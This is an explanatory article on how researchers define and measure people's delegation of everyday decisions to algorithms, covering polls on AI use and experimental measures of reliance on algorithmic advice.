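# Measuring how much everyday decision making people already hand to algorithms

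## What counts as handing a decision to an algorithm?

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer follows to turn inputs into a result, and people now let algorithms make or influence many of their daily choices. The software they use includes recommender systems, which select or rank items for a person, usually from records of past behaviour, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much choice people hand over, but their figures differ widely, partly because they count different things under the same name.

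Most of the cases can come up in one ordinary day. In the morning, a driver opens Google Maps, which combines past traffic patterns with live conditions, considers road quality and directness, and reroutes the driver automatically when it predicts a jam (Lau, 2020, *Google Maps 101*). At lunch, the same person tells Amazon's shopping assistant to buy headphones once they are 30% off. In the afternoon, they ask ChatGPT about a sore knee. More than 40 million people consult it for health advice every day, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). In the evening, Netflix's software picks the rows of films on the screen, the titles in each row and their order. Meanwhile, a robo-adviser manages the person's savings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's glossary entry *Robo-adviser* describes a program that collects a client's goals, income and risk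 tolerance through an online questionnaire, then creates and manages a portfolio.

### The stages of a decision

Software enters these five choices at different points. Each choice involves noticing the options, comparing them, choosing one, acting on it and checking how it turned out. The first four stages follow a classic engineering paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides what a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A single system can automate each of these four to a different degree, from not at all to fully. Checking is a separate stage for everyday decisions because a person who accepts an answer unchecked has given up more than one who tests it.

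An algorithm can take over any one stage of a decision and leave the rest to the person. Netflix mainly does the noticing, and the viewer still presses play. Amazon's assistant can compare products side by side, and the shopper then picks one unaided. A robo-adviser chooses the investments. A banking assistant that transfers £500 to a named friend only acts, because the customer has already decided everything. An algorithm can also do only the checking. *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of heavy chatbot users, describes people who worked through their options first and then took their analysis to the chatbot for reassurance.

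The noticing stage is the easiest to overlook. A viewer who picks from a few dozen titles on a home page chooses freely among those but doesn't consider the rest of the catalogue. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the general point about managers who use AI. It borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the manager keeps formal authority. One participant in *Beyond Tools* had the same worry about choosing only among a chatbot's suggestions. How strongly a menu steers choices at home is a separate empirical question, though *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they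 keep final approval.

### Exposure, reliance and delegation

Exposure means having an algorithm's output in front of you when you choose, whether or not it changes your choice. Reliance is how far your final choice moves towards the algorithm's advice. Delegation means letting the algorithm decide, either by having it act for you or by adopting its answer with little checking. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "delegation" similarly, for cases such as letting an AI's output stand without revision.

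Four mornings of one commuter's driving show how exposure, reliance and delegation differ. On Monday the commuter turns on the app to see the arrival time, ignores the faster road on the screen and drives the usual way, which is exposure only. On Tuesday the app warns of a jam, the radio confirms it, and the commuter takes the alternative. The commuter relied on the app, because its advice changed the route, but still weighed that advice and made the decision. On Wednesday the commuter follows the voice directions without looking at the map and ends up on an unfamiliar road, which is both reliance and delegation. On Thursday the commuter follows the directions in the same way, but the app happens to pick the usual road. The commuter has delegated the choice completely, yet a researcher who compared the route driven with the route intended would find no reliance.

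Counting mornings with the app open gives four out of four. Counting mornings with a changed route gives two, Tuesday and Wednesday. Counting mornings with a delegated route also gives two, but they are Wednesday and Thursday.

Studies of paid work draw a similar line but define exposure more narrowly. They commonly count a task as exposed if a language model, the technology behind chatbots, could halve the time it takes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, argue that exposure in this sense leaves the task with its owner, while delegation is "a change of owner". A radiologist may write a report much faster with a model but still have to read the images and sign. A model that could only generate text was little help in reconciling a bank statement, but an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, can finish the job if it has access to both sets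 of records.

In their data, the distinction matters less than the examples suggest. Across occupations, their scores for what agents could take over correlate at 0.93 with an established exposure index. But both are ratings of what the technology permits, and the correlation with observed use is lower, at 0.69. The close match between the two ratings is therefore weak evidence that exposure can stand in for what people actually delegate.

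### Inform, shape, act

Delegation also comes in degrees. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, devised a scale of decision authority, meaning how much of a decision the user assigns to the system, in order to classify people's financial chats with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It has three levels:

- **Inform:** the system supplies facts or explanations, such as the interest rate on a savings account.
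- **Shape:** the system analyses or advises, as when a user asks "Should I refinance?"
- **Act:** the system carries something out, such as moving money or investing a sum every month.

Amazon's assistant does all three. It informs a decision when it shows a year of price history, shapes it when it explains why a shopper might like an item, and acts when it completes a purchase at a set price. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes this last function, called Auto-Buy.

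The scale classifies requests, so its ranking can differ from how much of the decision a user hands over. "Cancel my Ocado subscription" ranks at the top, although the user has already made the decision and is only delegating the task. "Best mortgage for me?" ranks one level lower, although the user may follow the answer completely. Bilal and colleagues distinguish following an instruction from acting with some freedom ("Find the best savings account and move my money"), but they place both at the "act" level. A rise in act requests could therefore mean that people are delegating more clerical work but no more judgement than before.

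People considering using an agent also separate doing from deciding. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how they would want an agent to handle various tasks. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, 48.0% asked the agent to perform the task, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, and 25.6% asked for both. One respondent wanted the agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people judge separately how much work the AI should do, how closely a human should stay involved and who keeps the final say. Their evidence on the final say is weaker than quotations like this one suggest, because only 8.8% of answers explicitly reserved review, approval or override. However, the question did not ask about these directly,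 so people who didn't mention them may still have wanted them.

### A stricter definition

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define "AI delegation" more narrowly, as adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Asking a chatbot what can cause knee pain need not count as delegation, but deciding not to see a doctor because of its answer, without asking anybody else, would.

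The definition covers only "consequential" decisions, which excludes choosing a film for the evening and most routes to work. The rest of it is loose, because any one of the three shortcuts is enough and it doesn't specify how little verification counts as limited. People also often take a doctor's or a friend's advice without checking it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno respond that human advisers leave more room to contest their advice and work within structures of accountability, though this is more true of doctors than of friends.

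In June 2026, they judged that studies of people consulting AI about health, law, money and personal matters "do not yet establish widespread delegation" in this sense. Most of that research measures intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and very little observes what people do with the advice when the decision matters.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, but this figure doesn't measure how many then skipped an appointment or changed a dose. *Beyond Tools* offers more direct evidence of delegation. Some of its participants accepted and carried out suggestions without looking any further. One left travel planning to the chatbot but insisted on choosing a laptop personally because of an interest in electronics. These cases show that heavy users sometimes delegate in something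 close to the strict sense, but not how common this is.

To find where consulting an AI turns into delegating to it, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest checking whether people still follow the AI when it contradicts their earlier view or an expert's. They would also look for a drop in independent effort: people searching less, spending less time on the options, seeking fewer second opinions, and being less willing to justify the choice in their own words.

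### Decisions about people, and defaults nobody chose

When a bank refuses a loan because of a program's score, the bank has handed a decision to an algorithm, but the applicant has not, because the choice was never the applicant's. A single mortgage can involve decisions handed over by both the borrower and the lender. For example, a borrower might ask a chatbot whether to refinance, and the lender might then use software to rate the borrower. A measure of what people hand over themselves should count only the borrower's question. Adding the lender's decision would raise the total without any change in the borrower's habits.

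Defaults fall in between. The News International's *Google Maps announces it will show more 'eco-friendly' routes* reported Google's announcement that Maps would "default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint" when that route takes about as long as the fastest one. Google's help page describes a setting that controls whether the calculation includes fuel efficiency. A driver who has never opened that setting has let the app pick the road, but Google decided how to weigh fuel against time. It seems fair to count the choice of road as delegated but not the trade-off, since nobody can knowingly hand over a choice they did not know existed. Either way, the default is hard to measure. A survey would miss it because the driver has nothing to report, and the app's logs would record the trip as one more accepted suggestion.

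A public dispute among AI company leaders in November 2026 involved a similar distinction, between governing people and doing tasks for them. That dispute is one reason people are asking the question now. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for people to keep their agency over the future.

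Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported Amodei's reply to an Axios article: it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. Axios stood by its article. Amodei opposes giving governance to AI but sees clear benefits in many cases of AI completing a task, such as driving a car, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Under that distinction, choosing a route, a purchase or a savings plan counts as a task.

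### Why no single percentage exists

Calculating the percentage of decisions people hand to algorithms requires the total number they make, and researchers have no agreed count of the decisions a person makes in a day. There is almost no evidence for the popular figure of 35,000. Joyful Public Speaking (2022), a personal blog, traced it to a 2015 article that credited "various internet sources".

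Food is the one area with a well-known attempt to count daily decisions. In 2007 Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked the same people about a typical meal in parts (when, what, how much, where, with whom), multiplied by the number of meals, snacks and drinks, and got 226.7. Wansink and Sobal took the difference as a sign of "mindless" decisions. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025), Maria Almudena Claassen and colleagues at the institute attribute it to the subadditivity effect, in which people give higher totals when a question is split into parts. Someone who leaves three food choices a day to an app has handed over 21% of them by the first count and about 1% by the second.

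Even if people agreed on how to count delegated decisions, the count would treat small and large choices alike. A person who lets software pick ten songs and then chooses a mortgage alone has delegated ten of eleven decisions, but the share is close to zero if decisions are weighted by the money at stake. It is also unclear what counts as a single decision. Using a robo-adviser could count as one decision, made at sign-up, or as a new one each time the program trades.

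Part of this problem is already solved for paid work, because the US occupational database O\*NET contains 18,796 task statements and labour statistics supply the weights. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used these to estimate that tasks AI agents can take over at least in part fill 35.2% of the world's working time, and tasks they can take over completely fill 2.5%. There is no such list for household life, but Claassen and colleagues recommend defining food decisions concretely and in context, such as salad or pasta at dinner. The same approach works for algorithms if each figure, such as the share of trips on which drivers take the suggested road, covers one specific kind of choice.

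## What do people say they leave to algorithms?

Asking people is the simplest way to find out what they leave to algorithms, and pollsters in the US and Britain did so repeatedly in 2026. Some asked whether people use AI, some whether they notice the algorithms around them, and some how much they would let a machine decide. These questions measure different things, because someone can use a chatbot every day without letting it decide anything, or refuse to give AI any control and still follow Google Maps to work.

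### How many people use AI

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes and 24% used one daily. The figure was 33% in August 2024, when Pew asked instead whether people had "ever used" a chatbot. That wording also counted people who had tried one once and stopped, so the true rise was probably larger than 16 points.

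The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Part of the gap between this figure and Pew's 49% comes from the questions, because the Monitor counted past use and wasn't limited to chatbots. Part may come from the samples, because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling and the Monitor used an online sample without random selection. The two surveys almost agree on daily use, at 27% and 24%. Daily use is probably the better figure to follow over time, because people have less room to interpret a question about a daily habit.

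Pew also found that 42% of all adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice. These figures don't show how many people followed the answers they got.

Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to measuring a handover. In July 2026, it worked with the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. The survey asked whether AI now does all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task (Epoch AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). The most common was analysing data, at 7.1%, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7%. Because the question covers only tasks that someone else used to do, it excludes a worker who used to analyse the data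 alone and now leaves it to a chatbot, although that worker has arguably given up more.

Workers also told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. This figure may overstate how much they delegated, because a worker who checks a document line by line and finds nothing wrong also makes no edits.

Even the share of workers who use AI depends on how pollsters ask. In February, 38% of employed adults told Pew they used chatbots for tasks at work. In March, the figure was 55% in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks, such as writing or coding. The Rutgers researchers got 44% in July, so growth can't explain the differences. A list probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget, much as splitting up a question about meals raised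 the number of food decisions people counted.

### Algorithms that people do not notice

*Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, April 2025) reports that 79% of AI experts thought people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while only 27% of US adults said they do. The 52-point gap suggests that people don't notice much of the AI they interact with, but it doesn't measure how much, because the experts were guessing about other people and may have overestimated.

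The polling company Gallup (2025) tested awareness more directly with Telescope, an AI investor. Semafor reported that the survey asked 4,000 US adults whether they had used AI-enabled products in the past week and, separately, which products they had used, including Siri, Google Maps and Instagram. According to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), an estimated 99% had used at least one such product, but 64% didn't realise it.

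If Gallup had asked only the first question, it would have put use at roughly 36% instead of 99%. Any survey that asks about "AI" in general has the same problem, which affects trends as well as levels. If awareness rose from 36% to 50% while habits stayed the same, reported use would rise by 14 points, and a reader would conclude that people were handing more decisions to algorithms. The 99% figure is also flawed because it counts exposure, so it includes a person who opened Google Maps to check a shop's opening hours.

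Pew's trend shows how unstable such answers can be. To the question "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?", 28% of adults answered at least several times a day in December 2022. That fell to 22% in February 2024 and rose to 36% in February 2026. Chatbots were spreading when the figure fell, so the drop probably reflects a change in what people counted as AI rather than fewer encounters with algorithms. When Gottfried and colleagues asked which type of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots, 3% search engines and 2% social media. People who think of AI this way will leave out the software that ranks their films or picks their route.

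Naming a specific device first helps a survey measure delegation. Pew asked people whether they had a thermostat, explained that some models learn a household's heating and cooling patterns and adjust the temperature on their own, and then asked whether theirs did. Eleven percent of adults said it did. Such a thermostat makes a small decision many times a day, so this question measures delegation much better than a general one about AI. It still relies on owners knowing which model they bought, and 4% of adults weren't sure.

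People may notice an algorithm without having chosen to use it. In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for a report by King's College London, and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of US adults surveyed by Pew said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Counting all this contact as choices people handed over would overstate how much they meant to give up.

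### What people would let AI decide

British adults are wary of AI agents when pollsters ask about control in general. Censuswide, a research company, surveyed 2,000 of them for a study published in October 2026, and 34% would give an agent no control at all. Another 27% preferred an agent that prepares actions and waits for a person's approval, and 23% would let it carry out routine tasks but keep the larger steps for themselves. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA added the three groups together in the headline of its report on the study, *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) ("84% of Britons are not ready to give AI agents significant control"). Of these groups, though, only the 23% would delegate decisions, by letting an agent settle small matters without asking.

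Willingness to give an agent control also varies with age. Among people aged 55 and over, 47% would refuse to give it any, while 20% of those aged 25 to 34 would be comfortable giving it a high level of control.

Wheeler and colleagues asked about specific tasks instead. They wrote 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one random task from each area. Respondents had to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely and then say "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The five answer options ran from "none" to "the entire amount". Of 2,601 answers, 15.0% were "the entire amount", 16.0% were "none", and the other 69.0% were in between.

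People were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks, which averaged 2.40 and 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. Physical health, work and creative tasks each averaged just under 2. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and people rejected AI altogether in 31.8% of answers in that area. They were divided over financial tasks, giving AI the whole task in 17.0% of answers and none of it in 18.7%, both above the average across all areas.

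Some of these differences are about handing over work more than judgement. The communication tasks included translating documents and scheduling appointments, which people can delegate without giving up any decision they care about. In their written comments, 76.8% of respondents who considered appointment scheduling asked the AI to do the task for them. For support in emotional distress, 91.9% asked for help or collaboration.

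Trust in the AI was the best predictor of how much of a task people were willing to automate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points, after adjustment for trust and other factors. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after the same adjustment, even though people worried a lot about privacy when it came to money and mental health.

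The general public might hand over less than these respondents, 54% of whom used language models at least daily. That is more than twice the share of US adults who told Pew they use chatbots that often. Respondents were also told to assume that the AI could do the job, which removes a common reason to refuse.

The results of shopping polls can depend heavily on whether permission is mentioned. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults commissioned by the retail group Kingfisher, 28% were happy for AI assistants to buy things without their permission, according to Retail Systems' *Kingfisher research reveals 28% of UK shoppers trust AI to make purchases*. The Independent reported on another survey of 2,000 UK adults and quoted a claim that almost half of UK shoppers are ready for AI that completes the purchase. That claim doesn't mention permission, so a shopper who insists on confirming every order could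 agree with it.

Other British results are closer to Kingfisher's. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 72% of UK adults said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. IT Brief UK reported that the advertising group Dentsu found 65% were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them. So roughly three in ten Britons seem open to an agent that buys without asking, and a survey's sponsor can present that as enthusiasm or as resistance.

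People's willingness to hand over decisions also depends on the task. Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks, but few would let it move their savings or trade investments (Ingham, 2026, *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*).

In the best-known result from the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans said they would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Institutions make these decisions about people, so we can infer little from their answers about which choices the same people would let AI make on their behalf.

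### How far to trust the answers

People may want to look more independent than they are. In the King's College London survey, 42% of respondents said they deliberately limit how much AI they use. Many surely do, but it is also flattering to say so. Evidence that embarrassment distorts the answers is thin. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, only 14% told Pew that fear of other people's judgement was at least a minor reason for not using them, but that question can't identify people who use chatbots and deny it. Some workers have a reason to overstate their use. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI, and those who rarely use it may not want to admit that.

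Some respondents also use AI to help fill in the survey itself. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recruited people through two websites that pay for small online jobs and research studies, then asked whether they had done this. On Amazon's MTurk, 38.8% said they had, and on Prolific nobody did. A check for copied and pasted text had already flagged 89.5% of the people who admitted it, so most of the admissions were probably true. Wheeler and colleagues recruited partly through Prolific, which looks safer on this evidence.

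Random sampling avoids volunteers who sign up to earn money from surveys, but few of the people pollsters approach take part. For Pew's 2026 survey, 12% of those approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those invited then joined the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 87% of the active members Pew sampled completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Pollsters can weight the results by age or education, but they can't fully correct for a trait they haven't measured, such as a liking for new technology.

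Repeating the same questions would at least make the errors more consistent from one survey to the next. In October 2026 Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,015 US adults for the first wave of a tracker that will repeat its questions monthly. The list of AI services included an invented one, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to have used it. According to the documentation in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), small changes since the group's earlier polls, such as "past 7 days" in place of "past week", may affect the answers.

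A stronger check is to compare what people report with records of what they did. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) surveyed ChatGPT users with a short pop-up, linked the answers to their accounts and analysed their conversations with methods that protect privacy. The study used both sources because survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than how they behave. But the survey questions were mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. To check delegation in the same way, researchers would have to ask users how often they follow ChatGPT's advice and find out what they did after closing the chat, which conversation records usually can't show.

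## How is reliance on algorithmic advice measured in experiments?

Researchers measure reliance on an algorithm's advice by asking people the same question twice, once before they see the advice and once after. Psychologists devised this method, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" gives an opinion. The method is now standard in research on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people tell good AI advice from bad. In 20 of them, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

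### The two-answer experiment

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes a large experiment in which 1,994 people on Amazon's MTurk each made 40 predictions about speed dates. For each prediction, they read about someone who had been on a speed date, including how that person had rated the date, and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a computer model's yes-or-no prediction and could keep their own answer or change it. The real daters had recorded what they wanted, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong.

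In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, everyone earned $1.50, and some people, chosen at random, earned another $0.10 for each correct final answer. A bonus like this gives people a reason to use good advice and reject bad advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Such small sums may not change much. Yin and colleagues' bonus could reach $4, but they detected no difference in how often people with and without it followed the model.

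### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

Suppose someone guesses that a used bicycle is worth £100, an app says £160, and the person settles on £130. They moved £30 out of a possible £60, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the app would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1. (An appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2 for this person and no answer at all for someone who ignored the advice.)

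The formula fails when the app's figure matches the person's first estimate of £100, because the distance to the advice is then zero. Researchers have to drop that case, even if the match made the person more confident. If the app says £160 and the person overshoots to £175, the weight is 1.25, which makes no sense as a share. A person who distrusts the app and moves away from its figure, to £70, scores 0.5, the same as someone who moves halfway towards it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) uses the formula without the absolute-value bars, so that moving away gives −0.5. Small gaps also exaggerate small movements, so if the app says £102 and the person ends at £104, the weight is 2.

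The average weight people give to advice from other people is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) also found that people gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. To test whether people give an algorithm more weight than a human, researchers label the same advice as coming from one or the other.

The same average weight on advice can result from very different behaviour. The average is 0.3 if ten people each move 30% of the way towards the advice, but also if three adopt it outright and seven ignore it. The three who adopt it may have let the algorithm decide, whereas nobody in the first group has. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. The share of people who adopt the advice outright is a more useful measure of delegation than the average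 weight.

### Yes-or-no choices

Only one of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for numerical answers. The others asked people to choose between options, where nobody can move halfway, so researchers count cases instead. The two simplest counts ignore whether the advice was any good:

- **Agreement fraction:** the share of all final answers that match the advice.
- **Switch fraction:** the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their answer to match the advice.

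Other measures do take account of whether the advice was right. Over-reliance means starting with the right answer and switching to wrong advice. Under-reliance means starting with the wrong answer and rejecting right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these into two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the right answer.
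- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept the right answer.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Anna and Ben answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and get the same advice, which is right 80 times.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | 68 |
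| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 8 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 12 |

These counts give the following results:

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | 20/40 = 50% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18/30 = 60% | 0/12 = 0% |
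| Under-reliance | 12/30 = 40% | 12/12 = 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8/10 = 80% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Over-reliance | 2/10 = 20% | 0/8 = 0% |

Anna and Ben agree with the advice equally often, and both end with 76 right answers. Anna changed 20 of her 100 answers after seeing the advice, which raised her score from 60 to 76. Ben would have given the same answers without it. A researcher who saw only their final answers could not tell which of them had relied on the advice.

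The table is based on the assumption that nobody abandons an answer that matches the advice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) provides a little evidence for this. In its pilot with ten students, nobody changed an answer that matched the advice, so the main experiment showed advice only when it differed from the participant's answer.

Because agreement includes all these matches, Zhang and colleagues consider switching the stricter measure. Switching also seems more sensitive. When Yin and colleagues varied how accurate they told people the model was, this explained 6.1% of the variation in switching but only 3.6% in agreement.

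Researchers calculate over-reliance in different ways. Anna over-relied in 2 of the 10 cases where she started right and the advice was wrong, a rate of 20%. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all initial disagreements instead, which gives 2 out of 40, or 5%. Ten of the experiments they reviewed used an older approach that counts every case where the advice and the final answer are both wrong, even if the person was wrong from the start. By that measure, Anna over-relied in 12 cases out of 20, or 60%.

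The same problem affects comparisons between real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when the AI gave no explanation, while Schemmer and colleagues reported relative self-reliance of 71.9%. The two measures could produce a gap like this even if people behaved the same way in both experiments. Anna rejects 8 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 40%, but her relative self-reliance is 80%.

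A high score on one of the two relative measures can also mislead. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a program. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. They were mostly sticking to their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, though Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. When the program highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they did slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

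People's opinion of their own ability affects these results too. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and found that those who overestimated their performance relied less on the AI. Low reliance can therefore come from misplaced confidence as well as careful checking.

### Trust compared with reliance

Asking people how far they trust an algorithm would not measure their reliance on it, though it would be much cheaper than running a two-answer experiment. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and people can have one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

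Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments also collected subjective ratings, such as trust or confidence, and concluded that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ben, for instance, might well express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with him, even though its advice never changed any of his answers.

In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words raised relative AI reliance by about nine points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, but average trust hardly changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. A trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in reliance. More trusting people followed both right and wrong advice slightly more often, so trust is a poor indicator of whether someone relies on an algorithm wisely.

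Even asking people directly about their reliance works only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so it explained about 18% of the differences between people.

The speed-dating experiment is the best evidence for using questionnaires. In the study by Yin and colleagues, people who were told that the model was more accurate switched to its predictions more often and also reported trusting it more. Questionnaires can apparently detect a large difference between groups, even if they predict individual behaviour poorly. A national poll showing higher trust in AI would therefore be a reason to look for an increase in reliance, but it wouldn't show how much reliance had grown.

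### How far the measures carry over to daily life

The standard experiment asks people to write down their own answer before they see the advice, which they rarely do before opening an app in everyday life. This step changes their behaviour. A paper by He and colleagues lists it among the known methods for reducing over-reliance, because it makes people think before they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that it also anchored people to their first answers and lowered the reliance they measured. The standard experiment therefore probably understates how readily people follow advice that appears straight away.

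Researchers can show advice immediately to one group and none to another, then compare their answers. The comparison shows how far the advice shifts the group's answers as a whole, but not which individuals it influenced.

The switch fraction can't be calculated for people who have no first answer to switch from. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states that this kind of research assumes people can make their own prediction and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. A driver following voice directions through an unfamiliar city doesn't meet the first assumption, so the driver has no switch fraction despite having delegated the route completely.

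Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring delegation. They asked 72 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Half saw the AI's prediction before choosing between it and their own, and the other half had to choose without seeing it. The rate at which the first group switched to the AI's prediction did not differ significantly from the rate at which the second group handed it the decision. That hints that people may be as willing to delegate blindly as to follow advice they can see. But the groups were small, and the first group's rate covered only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, while the second group's covered all cases.

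Repeated use can also make the switch fraction misleading. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice learned to imitate it in their first answers. Similarly, someone who has used Google Maps for years may think of the road it usually recommends as their own choice. Their switch fraction would then fall as the app's influence grew, and a researcher who repeated the same experiment every year could mistake this for growing independence.

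Reliance may also depend on the stakes. The speed-dating bonus had no detectable effect, but Yin and colleagues warn that much higher stakes, such as those of a doctor's life-or-death decision, might. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth the effort of checking, as when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss. Experiments with small payments may therefore overstate how readily people would follow advice about a mortgage. Asking participants for a first answer has the opposite effect, and the size of either effect in daily life is unknown, so laboratory figures can't easily be corrected.

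Experimenters also choose how often the advice is wrong. The program that judged hotel reviews was normally right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews on which it was right only half the time, to observe enough mistakes. The over-reliance rate from such an experiment shows what people do when they receive wrong advice, but not how often they receive it.

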